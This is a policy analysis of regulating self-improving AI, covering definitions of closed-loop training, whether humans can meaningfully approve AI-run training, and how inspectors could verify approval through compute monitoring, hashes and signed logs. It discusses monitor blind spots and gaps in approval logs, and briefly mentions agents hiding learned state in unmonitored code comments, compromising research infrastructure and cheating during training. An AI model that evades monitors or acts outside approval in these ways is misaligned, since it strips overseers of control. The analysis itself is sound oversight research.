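One objection is that no real system is open-loop, since nobody can completely isolate a machine's inputs from its outputs. A company could freeze the weights of a translation model, but users would post its translations online. A year later, another team at the company might collect those pages as training data for the next version, and the model's output would become an input without anyone planning it. Worley answers that engineers can make a system effectively open-loop by having it ignore weak and unexpected signals. A statute could similarly count only feedback that a developer deliberately collects and uses.

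A closed-loop system is also easy to build from two or more open-loop ones. For example, one program might write practice questions from a fixed instruction, while another trains a model on whatever questions it finds in a folder and prints a test score. Neither changes its behaviour in response to results. But if someone adds a short script that copies the score into the first program's instruction and requests harder questions on the topics where the model did badly, the combination improves the model round after round with no human involved. If one company rents out the question-writing program and another the training service, both can truthfully tell a regulator that they sell no closed-loop AI.

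A reader of Worley's post described a more elaborate combination in which agents split a chatbot's answers into factual claims, check them against trusted sources and retrain the chatbot on the results. If the checkers accept a falsehood, the system may remove the correct version from later training data as an error, and it could never learn the truth. Each part has a legitimate use, and the danger comes from how they are connected. A workable ban would therefore have to cover the whole system and hold whoever connected the parts responsible.

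The third problem is that a system can look open-loop at one level and be closed-loop at another, as the chatbot with memory does. A law can deal with this by naming the level, but if it restricts only changes to weights, it permits an agent that rewrites its own instructions, and if it restricts changes to behaviour, it covers every program that remembers a user's preferences. In reply to a reader, Worley conceded that the distinction between open and closed loops becomes less useful here, and suggested minimising how much feedback an AI may respond to. That would make the definition a matter of degree, which is more realistic but harder to write into a criminal offence.

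A closed-loop AI could also be mistaken for an open-loop one until it had become uncontrollable. Better wording in the ban would not prevent this, because the developer may make the same mistake. For example, an agent might save what it has learned somewhere nobody monitors, such as in comments in a codebase that it will read again next week. The company would not apply for approval because its staff would not know the agent was learning.

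Finally, people will go on improving open-loop AIs, and the people and the AI together make a closed loop that can still produce something dangerous. A lab that builds ten successors, each with proper approval, may end up with the same model as a lab that automated the whole process, though people would have had ten chances to stop.

### The factory objection

A reader objected to Worley's proposal by citing factory controllers, in use since the mid-1990s, that rely on a method called model predictive control. The reader wrote that most advanced manufacturing processes use some form of it, often with neural networks that estimate the state of the process and predict how it will respond to a change.

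In a cement kiln, for example, software might predict every minute how different sequences of fuel settings would affect the temperature over the next hour. It applies only the first setting of the best sequence, measures the result and starts again. This is a closed loop by any definition, and a person who had to approve each setting would do the job worse than the software and soon get bored.

Such a controller does not have to learn. Its network may have fixed weights and respond only to new measurements, so a ban on unsupervised changes to weights would not cover it. The objection therefore succeeds against a ban on closed loops but is weaker against a ban on autonomous training. The objection still applies to controllers that adjust their own model of the process as the machinery wears, like the one in the table.

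The reader suggested copying control engineers, who already limit how far a system may adapt. They restrict the rate, direction and size of a change and set upper and lower limits that the system may not cross. The kiln's engineers might let the software move the fuel valve by no more than 2% a minute and keep it between 40% and 70% open. Even if the network's predictions go wrong, the kiln stays within a range that people judged safe in advance. Much as under FDA's change plans, a person approves the limits and the software is free to act within them.

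The fixed limits are as important as the rate. Suppose a shop allows its recommender to increase the share of gambling offers it shows by at most 1% each night, relative to the night before. Over 365 nights, the share could grow to about 37.8 times its starting level. If gambling made up 1% of offers at the start, it could make up nearly 38% a year later without breaking the rule. A ceiling of 2% would prevent this because it stays the same however much the share changed the night before.

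Bounds would work well for the recommender and the controller, whose owners can name the quantities that matter, such as a safe temperature for a kiln. They are harder to apply to a general model, because nobody knows a safe value for each of its billions of weights, and a small change to many of them can alter its behaviour a great deal. A regulator could instead bound test scores, but developers build a successor to exceed the last model's scores, so a fixed ceiling would limit AI progress itself. California's SB 27 would move in that direction. It would let state officials limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

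### Does a ban need a definition first?

Ben Lorica, a technology writer who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, thinks lawmakers have started in the wrong place. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a company's training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement, or whether letting the agent run experiments and select the best results would. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear and enforceable definition.

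Lorica suggests distinguishing bounded improvements from those that improve the process for generating further improvements. A reader of Worley's post made a similar distinction between a "utility loop", which makes a model better at a job that people have chosen, and an "intelligence loop", which searches for network designs that learn better in general. A ban based on either distinction would exempt the recommender and the factory controller but cover an agent that invents new training methods.

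Both distinctions blur when the job is programming. Cursor retrains Composer to be a better programming assistant, which is a utility loop. But a better programming assistant is also better at writing training code, so each improvement may help produce others. An edit that makes training 10% faster is bounded, since it does one thing and stops, but every later model benefits from it.

The best reply to Lorica is that a law can work with an imperfect definition if it requires companies to get permission in unclear cases instead of punishing them for guessing wrong. The FDA has long regulated "significant" changes to medical devices, though "significant" is no more precise than "self-improvement". It publishes guidance to help makers decide when to file, and a company that is still unsure can ask. Under Khanna's bill, a lab could likewise describe its coding agents to the agency and get an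 answer before using them. The Sanders–Casar bill needs a sharper definition because a wrong guess could mean 20 years in prison, and a vague criminal law may also have constitutional problems.

But this reply gives officials much of the power to decide what the law means, and they could approve everything or hold up routine engineering for months. A company could also decide that its work fell outside the definition and never apply. Lorica's demand is therefore reasonable if it is taken as a request for a better first draft, even if no draft will settle every case.

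A better draft might describe decisions rather than use the word "self-improvement". It could forbid frontier developers to let an AI system choose, without a human decision, the code, data or goals for training a model of similar or greater ability. That rule would not cover the chatbot, the recommender, the factory controller or the hobbyist. The trial-and-error run would be legal if people had chosen the problems and the scoring. The model that writes data for its successor would be legal only if a person selected which of that data to use. The agent's edit would be legal because a person merged it, as long as accepting a thousand such edits a day still counts as making decisions.

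## Can people meaningfully approve training that AI systems run?

An engineer who approves a thousand edits in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a one-line description and click a button, and a company could satisfy many versions of an approval rule this way. Approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has time to look at a change, understands it well enough to spot a bad one, and has an employer who will accept a refusal.

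### How much could a reviewer read?

Suppose a training run makes 100,000 updates to a model's weights and a reviewer spends one minute on each. The review would take about 1,667 hours, or ten months for one person who works 2,000 hours a year. A frontier developer could hire forty people and finish in about a week, but the reviewers would learn almost nothing from the updates, as with those to the STEP3 model.

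People can read individual attempts a model makes at problems during reinforcement learning, but there are too many to read them all. Reading 10 million attempts at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work for one person. A run with the step size described in *Every Step Evolves* would produce that many attempts in about 2,600 steps. One minute per attempt is also optimistic, since someone reading 250 tokens a minute would need more than four hours to read the longest attempts in that project.

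The table applies similar made-up workloads to the five levels of approval.

| Level | Illustrative workload | Reviewers' time | Could people staff it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update | 100,000 updates, one minute each | 1,667 hours | Yes, but they would learn almost nothing |
| Each batch of data | 10 million attempts, one minute each | 83 working years | Only by reading a sample |
| Each training run | One large run, five people for two weeks | 400 hours | Yes, for large runs |
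| Each successor model | One model, ten people for a month | 1,667 hours | Yes, if new models are months apart |
| Each research programme | One plan, three people for a week | 120 hours | Yes, but before most of the work exists |

The hours that would be wasted on updates would be enough for ten people to examine a successor model for a month. Approving training runs is also feasible if the rule only covers runs above a minimum size. Without that minimum, if 500 researchers have agents that each start 20 small experiments a day, reviewers would face 10,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, the company would need 104 full-time reviewers.

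### How much of the work have AI systems taken over?

The amount of code to review is growing quickly. Anthropic calculated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours a day to read it as closely.

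Anthropic's own software attributes the lines to Claude, and the company warns that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase implied that researchers' total output had at least doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Coding is only part of research, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the whole process, estimating that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them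 out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. None of the work reached full autonomy. At the level below that, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

So Claude did the work, investigated it and judged it. A consistent bias in its judgement would distort the 26% figure more than the rise from under 1%, so the rise is the stronger evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much time agents spend working. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of running agents for every eight hours of human work. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night on a successful one. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving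 AI*, cite a later OpenAI figure, an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher over five months.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. People also still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But agents are taking on some of the supervision. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, according to OpenAI's November figures. Someone drafting an approval rule might expect the human in the loop to do those checks.

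The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

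METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

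If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more, because progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose training runs and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must contribute three units for the total to rise from two to four.

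Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times the labour, rising to about ten times after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because the sample was small and people estimate their own gains poorly. Still, if the true figure is anywhere near ten, a reviewer would have to do about ten times as much work to give each project the same attention as before.

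### How well do people check machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

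Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

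Programmers who work with AI agents are closer to the people who would approve training under such a rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

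Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

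None of these people were approving a training run, which is easier than their tasks in some ways and harder in others. A safety officer deciding on a large run can take a week and consult colleagues, which the students could not. But the students had reliable gauges and the radiologists had studied cases with known diagnoses, while no gauge shows what a model will learn. An engineer could have thought carefully before approving every run at Cursor and still not have foreseen that Composer would learn to issue broken commands.

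The experiments apply most directly to frequent approvals in which a usually reliable system recommends "yes", as when engineers merge agents' edits all day. These engineers' behaviour is also hard to interpret from outside. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, and takes this as a sign of better code. It may well be, but corrections would also fall if reviewers had stopped checking.

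In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that having a human involved can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would require an agency to give evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. An AI law could likewise require developers to show that their reviewers catch bad training proposals.

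### Why would a company wait for its reviewers?

Even a capable reviewer takes time. The writer Gwern Branwen argued early on, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that this delay would push people out of the process. A tool AI gives advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts. Branwen argues that agents will be worth more to their owners because they don't have to wait for someone to read their advice. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to design their own networks. An approval rule would reserve these choices for people, so if Branwen is right, it would reduce capability as well as speed.

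Waiting for review puts a company at a greater disadvantage as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs ten weeks to develop an improvement and one more to review it. Review takes up 9% of the cycle. If AI cuts development to one week and review still takes a week, review takes up half the cycle. A competitor that skips review then completes 52 rounds in a year, while the company that reviews completes 26. If each round makes a model 5% better on some scale, the competitor's model improves 12.6-fold over the year and the other company's improves 3.6-fold.

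A company under this pressure can weaken review without abolishing it, by allowing an hour instead of a week or by counting how many requests each reviewer clears. Everyone notices the delay when a reviewer refuses a request, but nobody may ever trace a later harm to a particular approval. Since nearly all requests will be harmless, a reviewer who approves everything will look efficient and be right almost every time. Once reviewers work this way, approval is a formality, though the company's records may look the same as before.

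Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". In its stock market filing, quoted by Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, the company warns that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list everything that might go wrong in such filings, so this is not a plan, but Anthropic is telling investors not to count on models being verified before they are deployed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that in September the company's chief executive urged the industry to slow down while METR was measuring the company's own acceleration. Although METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding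 Up the Teams Building AI*), compulsory human approval could become one.

Companies can sometimes resist this pressure. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. But its managers had an obvious reason to stop, so the pause is weak evidence that they would stop for a reviewer with a vague worry. Branwen's argument is also weaker against a law than against a voluntary policy, because a law delays every competitor it covers. The argument remains as strong where competitors are abroad or can evade the law.

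### How could approval keep its meaning?

Reviewers can check a training run for common bad behaviour by reading a random sample of the model's attempts, but this is a poor way to find rare, serious failures. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, whether the run contains 100,000 attempts or 10 million. Reviewing that sample takes five hours at one minute per attempt. The reviewer also has to recognise the cheating, and one who misses half the cases has only a 78% chance of finding any. If the model cheats once in 100,000 attempts, the sample will almost certainly contain no cases.

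AI systems can search for the rare serious cases. IT之家 gives figures for Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, which made more than a billion decisions in August. One system checks actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 most urgent to people. At half an hour each, reading those 50 would take one person 25 hours a week, while reading everything flagged would take 1,250 full-time staff. Software can evidently reduce the workload to an amount people can handle, but we can't tell whether it selects the right 50 without knowing how many serious cases it misses, and the number of flags doesn't show that.

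Code review offers better evidence. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. All of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third is a real gain, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users.

A monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches, especially if the same company built both. Ginns and colleagues therefore want a second monitor from another developer to check samples of routine actions and all non-routine ones, and to report to an outside panel. People would need to approve only the steps that are harder to reverse. On paper, this design would have stopped three of five hypothetical incidents before they took effect, which is encouraging but no substitute for a trial. Researchers at the University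 of Galway, writing in Stuff, plan to study a different arrangement, in which a person monitors a debate between several AIs.

AI assistance reintroduces automation bias, because reviewers see the AI's verdict and may defer to it. A company could reduce the bias by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. It could also plant known bad edits or poisoned data in the review queue, since people tend to overlook things that rarely appear. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport scanners insert fake weapons into images of luggage partly for this reason.

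A rule could protect reviewers' time by capping the number of requests one person may approve in a day and making the rest wait. The cap would have to cover all the developer's significant training, because researchers will otherwise move their work to training that isn't capped. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59.2% in a week, but a 17.2% rise for other models made up about 85% of the loss.

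A regulator could also use planted faults to set the cap. Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 faults when they handle ten requests a day, but only 9 of 20 when they handle forty. The regulator could then conclude that forty a day is too many for meaningful approval, and the developer would have to employ more reviewers or submit fewer requests.

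## Could an inspector tell whether a human approved a training run?

A daily cap on approvals is useful only if a regulator can find out how many training runs a company carried out and who approved them. An inspector would need to know whether training took place, whether it matched what the company had declared, and whether a person had authorised it. Chips, electricity meters and network cables can provide evidence of training, and code, data and saved weights can show what kind it was. But authorisation leaves no trace in the computation, because the arithmetic that adjusts the weights and the finished model are the same whether an engineer or an agent started the run.

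The usual verification methods can only partly check a rule requiring human approval, because a person's agreement to a training run is not a property of the model, its data or its code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, such as a limit on training computation or a compulsory safety test, at the scale of thousands of chips running for months.

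### Did training take place?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by maturity. "Currently deployable" ones exist as products or working prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

An inspector could start with the chips. A registry would give each advanced AI chip a unique number and track it from the factory to the data centre. Ansari rates this as near-term. Without a registry, researchers have to work from sales figures and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of them.

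A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. Ansari rates a software version of this check as near-term and cites an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and need bulky cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a month, the amount above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Smaller sites look more like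 ordinary commercial buildings. Power readings also can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

Hidden sites are a bigger problem for a treaty between rival states than for a national approval rule, because the main data centres of frontier developers are well known and inspectors can visit them. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, although visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records already include the number and type of chips used and for how long. Those records don't cover chips the developer owns, and no single provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

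An inspector might learn from these sources that 8,000 chips had run at nearly full power for three weeks. The chips may have been training a model or running a finished one for customers, which engineers call inference. Software can often distinguish the two by patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Such classifiers work when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work.

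Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, 20 of which are undeclared training, and the classifier labels both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other jobs, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. That rate is good enough for choosing which jobs to investigate but not for imposing a fine.

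Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the chips do much the same work when a model attempts practice problems as when it answers customers. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to complete any part of verification by itself.

### Was it the training that the company declared?

A company might declare a run that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems but actually train a general successor. Both runs could use the same chips for the same three weeks. To tell them apart, an inspector needs evidence about the code, data and weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

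Most proposals deal with this by using hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A company can therefore hand over the hash today, keep the file, and prove later that the file has not changed.

In a scheme called proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during the run, lists the data used between them, and gives the hashes to the inspector. The inspector later picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training from the earlier one on the listed data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. If a run of 370,000 updates, like the STEP3 model's, had a snapshot every 1,000 updates, the inspector could repeat ten of the 370 segments using less than 3% of the original computing. The repeat training would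 run on a cluster that both sides trust, so the weights need not leave it. Ansari rates the method as requiring R&D, because nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taking fingerprints at the edge of the data centre instead. Devices on every cable in or out would hash all the traffic, and the company would store the originals. An inspector could then choose hashes at random and have a secure facility check the originals against the work the company declared. If a company misreports a fraction f of its records, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

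P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreported one record in a thousand. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far they have only a design. They also do not address whether the work was permitted.

Inspectors could check the declared size of a run using meters on the chips that count operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to alter the count. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. If chipmakers started now, inspectors could start relying on them sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

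| Method | What it observes | Access it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Records from makers and sellers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity | Utility records | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Site inspection | Chips and cables at a known site | Entry to the building | Deployable |
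| Cloud records | Chip-hours, chip types and network use | The provider's billing systems | Deployable |
| Workload classification | Whether the chips seem to be training | Readings of power, network and chip activity | Deployable with cooperation, near-term against evasion |
| On-chip metering | The number of operations | New or modified chips | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether the declared code and data produce the saved weights | Snapshots, data and a trusted cluster | Requires R&D |
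| Signed approval by several parties | Whether the required keys authorised the run | A cluster that refuses unsigned jobs | Speculative |

If governments trust none of these methods, they could disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips are off, which Barnett (2026) suggests as a last resort in *The Closing Window*. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a working chip is doing, but the owner loses all the income from a disconnected chip.

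### How would signed approval work?

The computation contains no evidence of a human decision, so a company would have to create that evidence separately. Suppose a developer wants to train a successor model on 8,000 chips for three weeks, and the law requires the developer's safety officer to approve the run.

1. An engineer writes a plan that identifies the code, the starting weights, the data, the scoring program and the maximum number of operations. Software calculates the plan's hash, h = H(plan).
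2. The safety officer signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. This produces a signature, s = Sign(key, h).
3. The cluster recalculates the hash from the job it has received and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the code or swapped the data, the hashes differ and the run does not start.
4. The cluster adds h, s and the time t to a log. It also calculates a running hash, L_n = H(L_n−1, h, s, t), which depends on every earlier entry, and sends it to an organisation outside the company.

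A year later, an inspector can ask for the plan, recalculate its hash and compare the log with the copy held outside the company. If the company has rewritten the plan to look more cautious, the hashes will not match. If it has altered an old entry in the log, every later running hash will be wrong.

The outside copy is essential because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a company that runs its own log still has to be trusted, even if nobody can delete entries from it. Website security already relies on public logs of the certificates that identify sites, so the infrastructure for outside copies exists. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes using such services to record decisions about AI agents, so that a third party can recheck any of them. It also describes signed receipts that prove one action followed the rules and can be made a condition of a later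 action. A company might then be unable to put a model into service without the receipt from an approved training run.

The cryptography in these four steps is ordinary, but it is much harder to build a cluster that its owner cannot run without the signature. Ansari describes a strong version in which several parties, possibly including governments, must all sign before training can begin, much like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one signatory failed to respond. Half of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require an authority's approval before training. An authority could issue paper permits and rely on inspectors, but it would then depend on the company to stop unapproved runs.

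### What does a signature prove?

A valid signature proves that someone or something used the safety officer's key on this exact plan, and the outside log can prove that this happened before the run began. The signature would be the same whether the officer studied the plan for a week, the officer clicked after four seconds, or a colleague or an agent used the key instead. Storing the key in a device that requires a touch or a fingerprint makes it more likely that a person was present, but it doesn't show that the person understood the plan.

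*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "intent gap" and concludes that more cryptography cannot close it. The gap grows when a person approves a broad goal and agents choose the steps. In Anthropic's April experiment, a signed hash of the research plan would have covered the agents' instructions but not the experiments they then designed.

*Authorization Architectures* offers two remedies. A person can approve each consequential action, or engineers can prove mathematically that an action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof is feasible for a limit like "no more than 10^23 operations" but hard to imagine for "look only for safer training methods", because nobody can define "safer" precisely enough.

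A signature also gives an inspector no information about runs that nobody submitted for approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this problem with an invented company that claims "a person approves every external email". For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation and the mail system recorded that the email was sent, but the server that issues permissions had no record of a permission for it. That email alone contradicted the claim, provided the server's log was complete. For another email, the company had lost the relevant part of the server's log, so an auditor could not tell whether a permission had been issued. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records covered every email and that each had a valid permission.

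The same test works for training. Suppose a developer's log contains 40 signed approvals for March and every hash is correct, but the cloud provider's bills include 43 training runs above the legal minimum. The log alone would not reveal the other three, because hashes protect only the entries that exist. The inspector finds them by comparing the log with the bills, which neither the developer nor its agents could write. The developer broke the rule three times if the log is complete, but if part of it is missing, the inspector cannot tell whether someone approved those runs.

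*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a way to make missing entries easier to notice. A separate program holds the keys an agent needs to use outside services and records each request as it signs or refuses it. It also sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If an administrator switches the program off, the heartbeat stops, leaving a gap that others can prove. This makes the design tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware, modelled on nuclear inspections, because no device can withstand every attack by a determined state. But the program directly records only actions that need a key. The agent's own software reports the rest, such as edits to local files, so a regulator would have to ensure that starting a training run always required a key.

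Existing law doesn't require records this specific. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, starting on the same delayed dates as Articles 14 and 15. As Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approved something.

### The same problem in autonomous weapons

Arms-control researchers have spent more than a decade on a similar problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch. An inspector could examine a drone's cameras, radio and missiles without learning whether a person or the software chooses its targets. Reading the software would not be enough either, because the drone's owner could upload a different version soon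 after the inspector left (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking human control after each attack. The operator's console would save the video the operator saw, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander would each carry a physical key, and the weapon would not work without both keys. The state would keep this record, while a sealed "glass box", whose design is public, would store its hash and the time. A second box on the weapon would record when it fired, which would have to be after the command. International inspectors would collect the hashes and could ask for the full record months later, at random or after a complaint.

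This closely resembles the signed training plan and has the same limit. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove a particular person gave the command. A developer could copy their remedy by recording the reviewer's screen, which would be practical for a few large runs a year. The recording would show which pages the reviewer opened and for how long.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for behaviour that people could not have produced, such as a drone reacting too fast for a human or a swarm too large for the available operators. Similarly, an approval log showing that one reviewer signed 600 plans in a day can prove that the reviewer did not read them properly, but a two-day gap between signatures doesn't prove that anyone read the plans.

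Another of Kallenborn's clues is a captured drone that seems unable to receive instructions, which would be strong evidence that it acted alone. The traffic records proposed by Cankaya and colleagues might allow a similar check on training. If no instruction entered the cluster before a run began, nobody outside started it. An instruction that did enter would be less conclusive, since an agent running elsewhere could have sent it.

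Training is harder to police than weapons in one respect, because the victims of an attack know it happened and can demand an investigation, but nobody outside a company sees a training run. An inspector has to establish that the run took place before asking who approved it. But a large training run can wait for a signature, whereas a weapon under fire often has to be used within seconds.

The weapons proposals also have no record of success. Eleven years after the first paper, Altmann still listed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating as work to be done. Some experts doubt any such scheme can succeed. Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, sees no way to distinguish the systems a ban would forbid from acceptable ones that already exist. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect inspections and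 intelligence to deter states, because the risk of getting caught would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That argument is weaker for AI developers, who can expect a concrete benefit from skipping approval if it lets them finish each round of research sooner.

### Asking the people involved

An inspector can also question people, since the missing evidence concerns a person. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. An inspector could ask the safety officer to explain a plan without notes, including what might have gone wrong and why the officer signed anyway. An officer who had never read the plan would struggle to do this. The inspector could then ask engineers whether the officer had ever refused a run and what happened next.

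Interviews are the only method here that could produce direct evidence of understanding, but people can lie or prepare their answers. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Large projects have had many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254.

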